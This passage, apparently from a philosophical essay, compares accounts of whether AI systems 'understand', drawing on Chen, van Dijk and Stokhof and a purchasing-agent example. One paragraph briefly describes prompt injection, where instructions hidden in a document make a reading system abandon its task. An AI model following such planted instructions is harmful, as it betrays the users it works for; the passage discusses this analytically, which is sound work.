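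An ability-based account doesn't have to count LOOK-UP as understanding. For a fall of 2.37 seconds, EQUATION gives a distance of about 27.5 metres, while LOOK-UP gives no answer unless someone has measured the distance for that time. The two accounts can therefore agree in practice if the tests include enough new cases.

Chen and colleagues connect this to safety because people often discover what a system doesn't understand only after it has failed, for example in healthcare or legal work. When a law graduate passes the bar exam, we infer that she can deal with cases unlike those in the exam, and we are usually right. GPT-4 scored in the top 10%, but this inference relies on what we know about people, so it may not hold for GPT-4. Chen and colleagues imagine an AI psychiatrist that can prescribe drugs for anxiety. One scientist trusts it because its internal representations look right,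 another because it does well on tests, and others look at its history or ask whether it has ever felt anxious. If they don't say which account of understanding they hold, they will argue about whether to let it prescribe while meaning different things by "understands".

Chen and colleagues don't recommend one account for every case. Performance may matter most for a system used as a tool. Internal workings matter more for one studied to learn about intelligence, and history and experience may also matter for a companion or therapist. This resembles the discretionary view, except that Chen and colleagues ask people to say which account they are using each time. A hospital could also avoid the word "understands" and ask whether the system detects dangerous drug combinations. But the hospital can test only for the dangers it has thought of, and people ask whether a system understands partly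 because they want to know how it will handle the others.

### Usefulness and travelling concepts

Van Dijk and colleagues take a pragmatic view of understanding, applying Dennett's intentional stance. They think we attribute understanding to people because it helps us predict what they will do and get on with them. So they ask when it would be useful to attribute it to a language model, and set aside whether the model "really" has it. In some cases another approach is more useful, as when we use physics to predict how a rover will land on Mars.

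Whether "understands" is a useful description can differ between communities. A user may find it useful to say that a chatbot has understood her question, but a scientist may have reason not to say so, because scientific explanations also have to fit with other accepted theories, such as those that link mental states to brain activity.

An advantage of this view is that usefulness can be tested. Anyone who said that BERT understood arguments would have wrongly predicted that it would pass the altered test. But van Dijk and colleagues also claim that "real" understanding is in principle inaccessible from outside, in machines as in people. That is plausible for experience but much less so for causal models, since Ameisen and colleagues could follow the steps from Dallas to Austin. Van Dijk and colleagues don't object to such research, but its results give people a reason other than observed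 behaviour for or against attributing understanding.

Stokhof's view is related but gives more weight to shared practices. He calls understanding a *travelling concept*, one that stays recognisably the same as it moves between practices but changes a little to suit each. On this view, looking for a single definition is a mistake. Explanation is another travelling concept. We expect different things when someone explains why a friend is angry, why an experiment failed or how to do calculus, and none of these is the one true kind of explanation. Likewise, a pupil can understand calculus well for a high-school student but badly for an engineer, so we can't say whether she understands it until we know which comparison we are making.

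It doesn't follow that people can apply the word to anything they like. Stokhof follows Wittgenstein in treating understanding as an ability to act, one he thinks belongs with others such as caring, deciding and answering objections. His watch reminds him to stand up every hour, even when he is ill. It responds to the time but can't tell when the reminder is pointless, so he says it doesn't understand. He also notes that a cheetah runs faster than any athlete, but nobody enters one in a race. Having an ability is not enough to make something a participant in a human practice.

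Stokhof therefore thinks that chatbots, which have no bodies and do little besides produce text, can't understand language in the way people do. If we call what they do "understanding language", we split the concept in two. He leaves open whether a single concept could cover both people and systems that also act in the world. For example, he isn't sure that a program that reserves a table has done the same thing as a person who reserves one. The purchasing agent falls between chatbots and systems that act in the world, since it acts, but only by sending text.

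One of Stokhof's arguments is weaker. An attacker can hide instructions in a document so that a system reading it abandons its task and follows them. Stokhof thinks people aren't vulnerable to this because they can reflect on what someone is asking and why, but employees regularly pay false invoices after getting an email that seems to come from their boss.

Van Dijk and colleagues would let the manager say that the agent understands the rule as long as this helps her predict what it will do. Stokhof would also want to know what part the agent plays in the company, for instance whether it can justify an order that the auditor challenges. His view better describes how people use the word, but it helps less when a sentence is used outside the practice it came from, as the auditor's sentence about deception was. For example, an engineer who says that the agent "understands the rule" may mean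 that it does so well by the standards of software, while a manager takes the comparison to be with her staff.

### Whether the parts can replace the word

"Understands" is harder to define in general than the other two terms. Definitions of "deceptive" differ about belief and intention, but all involve somebody being misled, and definitions of "goal-directed" all involve behaviour that leads towards some outcome. Accounts of understanding have less in common. Chen and colleagues begin from the idea that to understand something is to see how things hang together, but "see" could refer to an ability, a representation or an experience. A system can also understand some things and not others, and understand them more or less well, whereas a report either misled the manager or didn't.

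Understanding may be the easiest of the three to test once the target and the standard are specified. Someone could check the claim "The agent understands the supplier rule well enough to deal with lapsed approvals" in an afternoon with fifty invented suppliers, without establishing what the agent intended or what the manager believed.

The company could go further and replace the word "understands" with six separate findings. The engineer, who says the agent understands nothing, would then have to say which component is missing. If he means experience, the head of purchasing may agree and still let the agent apply the rule.

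Six findings might not show how the components work together. Chen and colleagues mention a person whose brain encodes Newton's law of gravitation but who often misapplies it. Similarly, an agent might contain an accurate model of the rule but get its answers from a shortcut. The company can check for this by altering the model inside the agent and seeing whether the answers change, but it has to think of running that test.

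The other loss is harder to make up, because a list of findings covers only what somebody tested. When a manager says that a new employee understands the rule, she is telling her colleagues that they can leave unforeseen cases to the employee. People can rely on the manager's word because they have long experience of how these abilities go together in human beings. They have much less experience of AI agents, and the taxi model shows that a system can predict routes well from a map that no driver would recognise.
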